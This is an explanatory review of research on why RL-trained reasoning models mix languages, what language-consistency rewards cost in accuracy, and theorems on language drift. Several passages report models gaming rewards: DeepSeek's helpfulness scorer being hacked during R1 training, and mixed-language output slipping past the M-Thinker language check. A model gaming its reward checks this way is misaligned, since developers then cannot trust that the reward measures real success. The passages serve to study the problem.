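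A cruder check might have caught the Thai response. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) identifies mixing by the script of each character, which easily separates Thai from English and Chinese. The paper needed the check because its main reward compares the meaning of an output with that of a reference text, and mixed-language text can have the right meaning. It describes the check as a hard constraint, but its formula only adds the two scores:

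reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × language

A mixed-language output with a similarity of 0.9 would receive a reward of 1.35, slightly more than the 1.3 for a consistent output with a similarity of 0.2. To prevent this, the language score would have to multiply or override the similarity score, as it does in LANG and M-Thinker.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also looked for a way around their reward. The reward counts lines, so a model could put a lot of English into one very long line and keep the short ones in the target language. In four of the five languages, the longest line in each response was longer on average than with the plain bonus (in French, 223 tokens against 184). But DeepSeek-V3 classified only 0.7% to 1.6% of these lines as mixed, so the model probably wasn't getting around the reward this way.

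No language detector would catch drift that stays within English. Detecting that requires a test of whether someone else can follow the reasoning.

### What developers do now

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) is the clearest recent statement by a major developer that it uses a language-consistency reward. The paper doesn't repeat the formula from *DeepSeek-R1*, so DeepSeek may have changed how it counts words or how much weight it gives them.

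The training of DeepSeek's next generation of models adds another way for language habits to pass from one model to another. The process in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) largely follows V3.2's, but on-policy distillation replaces the final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first uses fine-tuning and GRPO to train more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and programming. It then combines their abilities in a single model by having that model write its own responses and moving its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist.

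*DeepSeek-V4* describes several kinds of reward: length penalties that differ between reasoning modes, rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify, and grading by a model against written criteria for other tasks. It doesn't mention a language reward in its account of the specialists' training, or say that DeepSeek dropped the one in V3.2. If the specialists keep to one language, distillation could teach the new model to do the same more precisely than a reward does, because GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, whereas distillation compares the two models at each token. Suppose that, mid-sentence in English, the new model gives a Chinese word a probability of 10%, while the specialist gives it 0.01%. That word adds about 0.69 to the divergence that training is meant to reduce, so the correction applies where the switch would occur. But if a specialist often mixes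 languages, the new model will learn to do so too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, shows that DeepSeek still uses both reinforcement learning and this kind of distillation.

Researchers at other large Chinese technology companies are also working on the problem. M-Thinker has co-authors from Tencent's WeChat AI, LANG has co-authors from Meituan, and the gradual method has co-authors from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. These papers describe experiments on fairly small models and are not evidence that the companies use these rewards in their products.

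Some released models do not keep to the user's language when they reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. Only 6% to 10% of the lines in the models' reasoning were in the question's language. Instructing the models to use that language raised the share to between 8% and 18%.

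## How much accuracy does the reward cost?

A language-consistency reward lowers accuracy if a model trained with it gets fewer answers right than the same model trained in the same way without it. Few researchers have tested this directly. In the best-known comparison, by DeepSeek, the reward slightly lowered programming scores and made little difference in mathematics. Results from later experiments on other models range from no measurable loss to a loss of 18 percentage points. The size of the loss seems to depend mostly on which language the reward makes the model reason in and how well the model already reasons in that language.

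### DeepSeek's experiment

DeepSeek compared training with and without the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model than R1 that it had made by fine-tuning a Qwen mathematics model on R1's 800,000 examples. It did not report the same comparison for R1 itself. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the examples, but the small model still mixed languages during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* covers the experiment, which lasted about 5,000 steps, in one paragraph and one figure.

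With the reward, consistency held steady instead of declining. Accuracy on AIME was comparable in the two runs, and the LiveCodeBench score was lower with the reward, a loss DeepSeek calls "slight". DeepSeek doesn't quantify either difference, but the axes of its plots give rough bounds. The consistency plot runs from 86% to 100%, so even without the reward the model kept about 86% or more of its words in the target language. The LiveCodeBench plot runs from 38% to 50%, and that range covers the model's improvement during training as well as the gap between the runs, so the loss was less than 12 points.

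DeepSeek mentions no repeated runs or error bars, so a small loss on one of two tests could be chance. Small effects are also hard to detect on AIME, because each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Both tests normally pose their problems in English, so the reward favored reasoning in English, in which the model was already strong. Li and colleagues found that finished models of this type mixed languages on fewer than 1% of English mathematics problems. If the 7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, the reward would mostly have removed mixing on Chinese questions, for which DeepSeek reports no accuracy.

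DeepSeek summarizes the result as "a slight degradation in model performance", without distinguishing mathematics from programming, and the January preprint is equally general. Anyone who reads only the summary could take it for a finding about R1, or about reasoning in general. Later papers often describe the conflict between consistency and accuracy in stronger terms. Fan and colleagues, for example, write that putting consistency first "severely hampers reasoning quality". That may be true of some of the languages they study, which include Bengali and Swahili, but DeepSeek's experiment is not evidence for it.

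### What later experiments measured

*Magistral* reports that Mistral's measures against language mixing worked "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks", but gives no figure for this. It also reports that Magistral Medium improved by nearly 50% on AIME 2024 over the model it started from, so a language bonus is at least compatible with large gains. However, only a tenth of the English problems were translated, so the bonus mostly rewarded reasoning in English, and a loss in another language, such as Russian, might hardly show in the overall results.

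Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed figures. They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, the larger of which DeepSeek had used in its own experiment, on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They tested the models on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages, and averaged the results over four attempts. When they rewarded only correct answers, neither model gave a single fully consistent response in the five training languages. They compared this correctness-only reward with Mistral's bonus and with their own M-Thinker reward, which combines a strict language condition with a score for resembling the model's English reasoning.

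On the smaller model, the strict condition alone lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 31.7%. Adding the alignment score brought it back up to 35.6%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that M-Thinker "almost overcomes the trade-off" between consistency and accuracy, based on a comparison with the models before reinforcement learning. After two rounds of training, the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker scored 61.8% in the five languages, 3.2 points above its starting model. This shows that a developer can improve a model while making it consistent. Estimating how much accuracy is lost to the reward requires comparing M-Thinker with the model trained only for correct answers, which scored 65.9% after a single round. That comparison gives M-Thinker an advantage, because it had an extra round of training.

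Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, on mathematics problems in ten languages. On MMATH, it scored 28.9% after plain GRPO and 26.7% after GRPO with a language reward. It scored 29.4% with their own method, LANG, which gives the model hints during training. In their introduction, however, they claim that LANG improves accuracy over plain GRPO by 24.1% on MMATH and 18.7% on a second test, PolyMath. The tables instead support the description in their results section, where the same figures are relative gains over GRPO with a language reward, on a score that counts only correct answers in the right language.

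Fan and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, but some of its published scores cannot be right. For example, they report that after GRPO with a language reward, 17.7% of the model's answers to Thai questions were both correct and in Thai, but only 15.5% were correct.

The broadest study, *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, August 2026), trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on computer-generated puzzles in 11 languages. It gave a bonus either for reasoning in English or for reasoning in the question's language. The bonus was worth half as much as a correct answer, and only correct answers could earn it. In languages the models had trained on, English reasoning scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model.

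Every run in this study had a language reward, so the accuracy gap is between reasoning in English and reasoning in the user's language, not between training with and without the reward. The two gaps should be similar for a model that would have drifted into English without the reward.

The table brings these results together. The studies define consistency differently, so those figures are comparable only within a study.

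| Study and model | Questions | Language reward | Consistency without and with the reward | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | AIME and LiveCodeBench | Share of words | Declining; stable | Mathematics comparable, programming slightly lower |
| *Magistral* | Reasoning tasks | Bonus of 0.1 | Frequent mixing; little mixing | Described as maintained |
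| Zhang and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Five languages | Bonus of 0.1 | 0%; 0% | −3.2 |
| The same, 1.5 billion | Five languages | M-Thinker, one round | 0%; 99.2% | −14.4 |
| The same, 7 billion | Five languages | Bonus of 0.1 | 0%; 76.0% | −9.3 |
| The same, 7 billion | Five languages | M-Thinker, one round | 0%; 99.2% | −8.8 |
| Fan and colleagues, 7 billion | Ten languages | Added to GRPO | 11%; 99% of correct answers | −2.2 |
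| Dobler and colleagues, up to 8 billion | Languages seen in training | Question's language instead of English | 94.9% with the reward | −1.3 to −4.1, relative to English |

The losses of 2.2 and 14.4 points differ greatly, but so do the models' gains from training. As a share of those gains, the loss was substantial in all three studies. Plain GRPO raised Fan and colleagues' model by only 5.1 points, and adding the language reward erased more than two fifths of that gain. Zhang and colleagues' smaller model gained 15.2 points from training on correct answers alone, and lost nearly all of that with M-Thinker's first round. Park and colleagues' proportional reward, which kept a Llama model mostly in Ukrainian, erased about half the gain.

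### Accuracy depends on the language the model ends up using

Several cases in which a language reward failed suggest that accuracy doesn't fall mainly because the language reward competes with the reward for correct answers. That competition could lower accuracy whichever language the reward favoured.

Mistral's bonus worked on Zhang and colleagues' larger model in four languages but failed completely in Korean.

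| Questions | Consistent responses with the bonus | Accuracy, correct answers only | Accuracy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 99.1% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| French | 99.5% | 65.7% | 57.9% |
| Thai | 90.2% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Japanese | 91.2% | 66.1% | 47.0% |
| Korean | 0.0% | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Where the model changed its language, accuracy fell by between 5 and 19 points. In Korean, where it did not, accuracy rose slightly.

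Fan and colleagues' results on PolyMath, a test in 18 languages that gives harder problems more weight, show a similar pattern. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 14.5% both with and without the language reward, but the model trained only for correct answers had already mostly stayed in the question's language, so the reward had little to change. Two exceptions were Bengali and Thai, where the reward restored the question's language and accuracy fell from 15.7% to 9.0% in Bengali and from 14.7% to 11.2% in Thai. In Swahili, most correct answers were in another language even with the reward, and accuracy rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In the other seven training languages, average accuracy rose from 15.9% to 16.3%.

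Dobler and colleagues found that, for a few training languages, two of their models kept reasoning in the question's language even though the reward favoured English. In those cases, their scores were close to those of models rewarded for using the question's language. When the reward did get the two models to reason in English, it consistently improved their results.

The main table shows that Zhang and colleagues' smaller model lost 3.2 points with Mistral's bonus, although it ended up with no consistent responses in the five languages. The bonus may have affected early training, before the model stopped using those languages, or the runs with and without it may have differed by chance. If chance alone can produce a gap of 3 points, a single pair of runs is weak evidence of a "slight" loss like the one DeepSeek reported.

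### Two strong languages, or one weak one

DeepSeek wanted R1 to stop mixing English and Chinese, both of which it handled well. Most later experiments made models reason in languages they handled less well. Zhang and colleagues chose their five training languages partly because DeepSeek's distilled models were weaker in them than in English and Chinese, but they tested in all seven languages. The table compares training on correct answers alone with one round of M-Thinker.

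| Questions | 1.5 billion, correct answers only | 1.5 billion, M-Thinker | 7 billion, correct answers only | 7 billion, M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.4% | 55.0% | 69.2% | 67.9% |
| Chinese | 48.5% | 49.2% | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| Portuguese | 52.6% | 46.0% | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 43.8% | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| Thai | 41.6% | 28.9% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| Japanese | 51.1% | 34.4% | 66.1% | 53.9% |
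| Korean | 50.2% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 52.2% |

The Chinese result for the smaller model is the closest parallel to DeepSeek's problem. After training on correct answers alone, only 55% of its responses to Chinese questions were entirely in Chinese. With M-Thinker, 92% were, and accuracy did not fall. The consistency carried over from the other five languages, since neither model trained on Chinese questions.

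Fan and colleagues did train on Chinese, and the language of their 7-billion-parameter model's answers changed even more. Without a language reward, the model answered 28.3% of the Chinese MMATH problems correctly, but almost never in Chinese. With the reward, it answered 28.2% correctly, mostly in Chinese. Accuracy again fell most in Korean, from 31.3% to 25.0%.

These comparisons cannot rule out a small loss of accuracy. MMATH draws on four sets of problems, and the smallest has 15. If all four sets count equally, one problem from the smallest can move a language's score by 1.7 points. But a loss in Chinese as large as the one in Korean would have been obvious.

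Dobler and colleagues also found that the advantage of reasoning in English was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. With one of their smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reasoning in Chinese was slightly better. After training on Chinese puzzles, its score on new kinds of task in Chinese rose by 25.9 points if the reward favoured Chinese, and by 24.6 if it favoured English. In German and French, English reasoning led by less than a point.

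There is little sign that accuracy falls much when a model stops mixing two languages it is strong in, though only DeepSeek's experiment tests this directly, on a single small model. There is much better evidence that reasoning in a weak language lowers accuracy. The loss ranged from a few points to 25 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and their 7-billion-parameter model lost less than the smaller one in all five training languages.

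Li and colleagues found that a finished model lost 5.6 points when they blocked English words. Training for consistency may reduce accuracy less, because a model trained with a language reward can practise reasoning in the required language.

### Can better training recover the loss?

If weak reasoning in a language causes the accuracy loss, improving that reasoning should reduce it. The design of the language reward seems mainly to affect whether the model changes language at all. On Zhang and colleagues' larger model, the lenient bonus lowered accuracy by 9.3 points and produced 76% consistency, while M-Thinker lowered accuracy slightly less and produced 99%. Part of M-Thinker's advantage may come from its alignment score rather than its strict condition, which Zhang and colleagues did not test alone on that model. The 99% may also be too high, because mixed-language responses sometimes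 passed the language check in the reproduction by Wang, Liu and colleagues described earlier. Any help the model got from undetected English would make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is.

Zhang and colleagues' initial fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.2%, but this drop does not explain M-Thinker's lower score. Training on correct answers alone started from the same fine-tuned model and raised accuracy to 50.0%. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, M-Thinker still reached 99.2% consistency, and its accuracy was only 2 points lower than with fine-tuning.

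That result is surprising because the original model had almost never reasoned in Japanese, Korean or Thai. It may have depended on how Zhang and colleagues selected the training questions, which meant that there was usually a successful example for the reward to reinforce.

A second round of training recovered more of the lost accuracy, raising the smaller M-Thinker from 35.6% to 42.7% and the larger one from 57.2% to 61.8%. Some of the loss after one round was therefore temporary. It is unclear how much would be permanent, because Zhang and colleagues did not give a second round to the models trained only for correct answers.

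LANG's hints seem to have removed the accuracy loss, at least on average. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LANG scored 29.4% on MMATH, half a point above plain GRPO. In Thai, which was a training language, the score was 27.4% with plain GRPO, 23.6% with the added language reward and 28.6% with LANG. But in Korean, which was not a training language, LANG scored 25.2%, about the same as GRPO with a language reward and well below plain GRPO's 31.3%.

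The comparison is not entirely fair, because LANG was trained with hints from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and plain GRPO was trained without hints. To measure how much accuracy is still lost to consistency, Fan and colleagues would need to give the same solutions, in English, to a model trained only for correct answers. LANG might then be less accurate again. Even so, the result shows that a developer who provides extra help can make a model consistent and at least as accurate as one trained with plain GRPO.

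A language reward could also lower accuracy in a language the model handles well, by reducing the variety of solutions from which it learns. Wu and colleagues found that sampling responses in several languages worked better than sampling only in English. When they trained one model for twice as long as in their main experiment, its accuracy on English questions peaked after the fifth pass through the data and then declined, by which time it was reasoning almost entirely in English. They think the loss of variety was the likely reason, although ordinary overtraining could have the same effect. They did not test a language-consistency reward. Researchers could test whether variety matters here by comparing a reward used throughout training with one introduced only in the last part.

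### Losses and gains on other tasks

The average gap in Dobler and colleagues' study is small, but some models did much worse in particular languages. When they trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Bengali puzzles and rewarded reasoning in Bengali, it scored well below the original model on easy mathematics problems. With a reward for reasoning in English, it scored substantially above the original. The 1-billion-parameter version failed in the same way in Swahili but not in Bengali, and the larger model had no such problem in Swahili. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, got worse at hard mathematics after training to reason in Chinese. Training a model to reason in a given language may therefore reduce accuracy in one model but not in another.

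These scores are averages over questions in all the tested languages. They show damage to the model's earlier abilities, not just weaker reasoning in the new language.

Rewarding English reasoning did not always prevent such damage. With that reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hard mathematics fell by an average of 14.1 points in the language it had trained on and 18.1 points in other languages. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided the problem. The language of the training questions can therefore reduce accuracy independently of the language of the reasoning, and a researcher who changed both at once could wrongly attribute the loss to the reward. Dobler and colleagues did not use a KL penalty. Adding one might have limited the damage, but it might also have reduced the gains.

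Two features of the study may also have made the average gap smaller. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the question's language only if a model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its attempts, which excluded some of the least promising cases. The puzzles also became harder only as the model improved, so a model that was weak in a language could start with puzzles it could solve. However, the main comparison left out eight of 50 pairs of runs because a reward had failed to control the language, and this increased the average advantage of English from 2.4 to 2.8 points. They ran each combination only once, so the averages are more reliable than any individual result.

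Outside mathematics, a language reward can raise scores. Fan and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU-ProX, which has exam questions on many subjects in 29 languages. The original model scored 35.9%. Plain GRPO lowered this to 21.0%, while GRPO with a language reward raised it to 39.9%. The reward also helped a little on two tests of everyday reasoning, but on a third, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the score was 3.5 points lower than with plain GRPO.

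Part of the 18.9-point gain on MMLU-ProX may come from how the test is scored. A program extracts the answer from the model's response, and it might miss a correct answer if the model replies in English to a question in another language. Regrading a sample of responses by hand would show how much of the gain comes from better answers.

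## Must an unrewarded property drift, and must correcting it cost reward?

Training that rewards only correct answers allows the language of the reasoning to change but doesn't force it to. Preventing that change might or might not reduce accuracy. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University prove that any limit on drift also limits reward. The proof is valid, but its definition of drift is so broad that the result has little bearing on language mixing. An argument from translation suggests that a model can often reason in one language without losing accuracy, provided training can find such a model.

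### Why language mixing is not reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted to encourage. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how this happened while DeepSeek was training R1. The problem lay in the model that scored how helpful R1's responses were. DeepSeek trained this scorer on 66,000 pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3 judging which response in each pair was better. V3 judged each pair four times in random order, and DeepSeek dropped the pairs with similar scores. It also kept the better and worse responses to comparable lengths so that the scorer would not simply favour long ones.

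These precautions were not enough. Over about 700 training steps, the helpfulness score climbed while the model's success rate on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The falling success rate shows that the score had stopped tracking the model's overall quality, but it is only indirect evidence of hacking because it doesn't show what people thought of the highly scored responses.

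Language mixing doesn't involve this kind of mismatch between the score and the task. When R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and the checker marked its answer right, the answer was right. The checker measured what DeepSeek had designed it to measure, which didn't include language.

Reward hacking and language mixing also need different remedies. More training on a hacked reward can make the model worse, so a developer has to repair the scorer or stop early. Rewarding correct answers kept improving R1-Zero's accuracy as training continued, but DeepSeek had to add a language reward to get reasoning in one language as well. A model can then hack the added reward. In the reproduction of M-Thinker, a mixture of Thai, English and Chinese passed the language check.

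Language mixing should not count as reward hacking just because people also wanted readable reasoning. If failing to meet an unstated wish made a correct answer a hack, the term would no longer separate false successes from real ones.

An added reward may also leave part of the intended behavior unspecified. Dobler and colleagues rewarded some models for reasoning in the question's language while training them on questions in a single language. When tested in languages absent from the training, these models did only 35.0% of their reasoning in the question's language and 51.0% in the language of the training questions. If every training question is in French, "reason in the question's language" and "reason in French" earn the same reward, so training does not favor the intended rule. Models trained on questions in 11 languages consistently reasoned in the question's language, even in languages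 absent from their training.

### A definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller compare a model's text with human language. For a question *x*, let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that a person would write the chain of thought *z* and the answer *y*, and let π(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability of writing the same thing. The drift on that question is the KL divergence

Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

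where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought and answers. The model's overall drift is the average over questions. It is zero if the model writes everything exactly as often as people do. Nobody can calculate *P*, but the proofs only require that it exists and stays fixed.

The measure penalises a model for giving low probability to text that people write, not for writing text that people can't read. A model that writes ordinary human text half the time and gibberish the other half still gives each ordinary text half its usual probability, so its drift is only ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that always wrote the same flawless English solution would have infinite drift, because it would give zero probability to every other solution a person might write.

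### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller's Theorem 1 concerns reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and prove that drift in such a sequence has no upper limit.

The proof constructs an extreme case. For each question, take the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and put the correct answer after it. Let π* be a model that always produces this output, and let π₀ be the model before training. Now blend the two:

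πₙ = π₀ / (n + 1) + (1 − 1 / (n + 1)) π*

The blend is at least as accurate as π₀, because π* is always right. But every other output has only 1/(*n* + 1) of its original probability, which raises the drift by about ln(*n* + 1). Increasing *n* can therefore make the drift arbitrarily large without losing any reward.

Theorem 2 is about supervised fine-tuning, with a training run defined as any sequence of models whose fit to a fixed set of examples never gets worse. The model's drift from human language always has a finite limit, because the examples, which contain reasoning as well as answers, stay at a fixed distance from human language, and the model can't move further from them than it was at the start.

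That limit may be very large, because it grows with the largest ratio, across all possible texts, between how likely people are to write a text and how likely it is to appear in the examples. The ratio is very large for a text that people often write but that almost never appears in the examples. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a fine-tuned model may drift further than one trained by reinforcement learning on the same task.

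An experiment without reinforcement learning shows how much a neglected ability can deteriorate. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version further pretrained on more than a trillion tokens of mainly mathematical text in English and Chinese. Both were fine-tuned on the same 20,000 English solutions and tested on MATH-500 in nine other languages. The mathematical version scored slightly higher when the models reasoned in English (81.4% against 80.4%), but much lower when they reasoned in the question's language (12.6% against 32.3%). In the question's language, it scored 21.2% against 67.2% in French, and 39.8% against 76.2% even in Chinese, which was part of the extra pretraining.

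By Theorem 3, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. To maximise its reward, a model must always give the correct answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift. The best model within any finite limit is therefore imperfect, and blending in a little of the perfect model would improve it. Since no model within the limit is better, the improved model must exceed the limit.

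### Why the theorems don't settle the question

Theorem 1 establishes what answer-only training permits. A sequence of models may satisfy the theorem's conditions even if no training algorithm would produce that sequence. Nothing in the proof implies that GRPO would move towards the least human chain of thought, and the model may never sample such a chain.

Theorem 3 does not show that the reasoning has to change, because, as Sullivan and Koller concede, the drift can come entirely from the answers. They still count this as language drift. They argue that if a model kept writing typical human reasoning but gave correct answers to a question people usually get wrong, it would be attaching a new meaning to the old words.

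But a model could also write better reasoning in ordinary words. People were very unlikely to write the first correct proof of a difficult theorem, yet mathematicians can read it. The definition counts such a proof as drift because it compares whole texts and doesn't separate new ideas from new language.

The loss of reward may also be tiny. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model learns to make fewer mistakes, but whichever answer it gives, it writes the reasoning that people who reach that answer would write. Its drift then comes entirely from being right more often.

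| Model's wrong answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

With a drift limit of 1.06, this model can be right 99.9999% of the time. A looser limit would still allow a higher reward, as the theorem requires, but it would add at most one correct answer in a million. Sullivan and Koller don't establish how steeply reward rises with drift, and they note that some tasks may need very little drift.

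A rule that all reasoning must be in English is a different kind of limit. In the theorems, a model is any assignment of probabilities to chains of thought and answers, so one possible model writes only English and always answers correctly, and the rule need not reduce reward. This conclusion is no more realistic than Theorem 3, because a model in the theorems can answer correctly whatever it has written, whereas a real model may need its reasoning to work out the answer.

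Sullivan and Koller also doubt that language mixing is drift in their sense, since bilingual people mix languages too. If *P* includes those people, a reward for keeping to one language could increase drift. They nevertheless suggest that Theorem 3 may explain the small loss DeepSeek reported from its language reward. The theorem is equally consistent with no measurable loss, so DeepSeek's result does little to support it. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3 experimentally.

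### An experiment on unfamiliar tasks

Sullivan and Koller's experiment concerns a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning changes a model's language when the task is new to the model. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, once by fine-tuning on the written solutions and once with a variant of GRPO that rewarded correct answers. After choosing the best settings for each method, they trained each model with each method on five random seeds, 30 runs in total.

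To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models predicted the trained model's answer from the partial text, without the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The legibility figures in the table summarise the difference between the two training methods across the ten points. A negative figure means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

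| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Before training, the base models kept going after they answered, inventing and answering new questions. The table's accuracies before training therefore count a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would solve after training, and about two thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model keeps its usual language when training only has to draw out an existing ability, and develops new language when the model has to discover new behaviour.

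The fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models were more accurate, which might have made them easier to follow. But when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, the differences barely changed: −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen. To check that the models were using their reasoning, they also replaced a chain of thought with one written for another question, which made the original answer much less likely.

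Three models are not enough to establish the explanation, because Qwen differs from the other two in more than initial skill. The comparison is also between two kinds of training, not between a model before and after reinforcement learning, so part of the gap could come from fine-tuning, which taught the models the concise style of the GSM8K solutions.

The measure depends on the order of the text as well as its clarity. In one example, a boy sells DVDs to eight customers. The fine-tuned Llama model began by calculating how many DVDs the first three customers bought, while the other model began by restating the number of customers. Both texts were easy to understand, but a reader who saw only the opening would have learned less from the second.

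Other examples do show odd language. When asked for the price of grooming a dog after a 30% discount, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning called the $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog", but still reached the correct answer of $70. In another solution it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" where it should have subtracted 2 from 25.

Learning new abilities is a poor explanation for cross-lingual collapse. The models that Park and colleagues trained could often already solve the problems in English, and their reasoning collapsed into English where they had already used some English. In those cases, training changed the language by drawing out an existing ability.

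### Does drift happen by default?

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the evidence from large commercial models. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning normally causes significant drift in meaning unless developers intervene. The main example is OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Another participant replies that many other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, reason in something close to ordinary English.

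However, developers may have trained those models to write readable reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1. The second participant objects that no observation could count against the theory if undisclosed training can explain every model whose reasoning is readable.

According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, and they were more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. The rate did not increase steadily from one model to the next, since it fell slightly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and then rose more than fortyfold. Without knowing how OpenAI trained each model, outsiders can't tell what caused the jump.

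In eight of the fifteen runs in Park and colleagues' controlled experiments, the model kept reasoning in the question's language without being rewarded for it. Drift is therefore not inevitable, at least over runs of that length.

### The argument from translation

Suppose a model solves an English problem with reasoning that is partly in Chinese. A translator puts the Chinese passages into English, and the model reaches the same answer from the translation. A second model that wrote the translated version from the start, and did so for every problem, would earn the same accuracy reward as the first and a perfect score for consistency.

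If training can reach such a model, the two rewards don't conflict. Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *C* its language consistency and λ the weight of the language reward, so that the total reward is

A + λC

A model with the highest possible accuracy and perfect consistency has the highest possible total reward for any positive λ. If accuracy falls when a developer adds the language reward, either no such model exists or training didn't reach it.

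If the best model that keeps to one language is even slightly less accurate, the outcome depends on λ. With equal weights, as in DeepSeek's reward, a model with 80% accuracy and 90% consistency gets a total reward of 1.70, while one with 78% accuracy and full consistency gets 1.78. Training then favours the second model, so the correction lowers accuracy but raises total reward.

R1 is some evidence that a model can be more consistent in its language than R1-Zero and just as accurate. The two share a base model, and R1 did slightly better on AIME even though DeepSeek had trained it to keep to one language. The other differences in their training don't matter here, because the question is only whether such a model is possible. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese mathematics olympiad, so the question is still open for that test.

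### The cost of finding such a model

A model may be able to reason well in a language and still do badly when first made to use it. Barua and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled models on AIME problems in nine languages other than English. Switching the 32-billion-parameter model from reasoning in English to reasoning in the question's language reduced its accuracy by 28.8% on average. In every language, the larger model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model did on the English problems.

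Training a model to reason in each language can greatly narrow the gap with English reasoning. Dobler and colleagues trained their models this way and found average gaps of only a few points, which they contrast with the double-digit losses in earlier work that involved little or no such training. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even after training, the smallest Gemma model scored more than ten points higher on easy mathematics problems in Spanish, Thai and Swahili when it reasoned in English.

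Barua and colleagues also tested something close to the translation argument by fine-tuning models on English chains of thought translated into other languages. This worked better than fine-tuning on reasoning that a large model had written directly in those languages. Good reasoning can therefore remain useful for training after translation, even when models are bad at producing it in the target language.

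Restricting the language from the start may make the search harder, since Wu and colleagues' models learned more when they sampled reasoning in several languages. Sampling in several languages also helped with GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts the probability of whole outputs instead of single tokens, raising average accuracy on translated school mathematics problems by 6.6% over ordinary GSPO.

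### Where the argument could fail

The argument assumes that a model can use a translation as well as the original. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by giving a model a school mathematics problem with reasoning it had written for the same problem in another language, and having it answer immediately. One of DeepSeek's distilled models usually answered more accurately when they had translated Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English than with the original text.

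The same content can therefore be more useful to a model in English than in Swahili. This supports the argument if the target language is English, because translating into English should then do no harm and may even help, but it weakens the argument if the target language is Swahili. However, the researchers used Google Translate, which may have smoothed out clumsy passages and so changed the content slightly. They also tested a fixed model, and further training in Swahili might have narrowed the difference.

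A successful translation test can also mislead, because a model that reached its answer without relying on the text will give the same answer after any translation. Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and counted how often the model's answer matched the false number. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, this happened 12% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, so in English the model seldom depended on that sentence alone. A convincing test would have to show that the answer stays the same when the reasoning is translated but changes when its content is changed.

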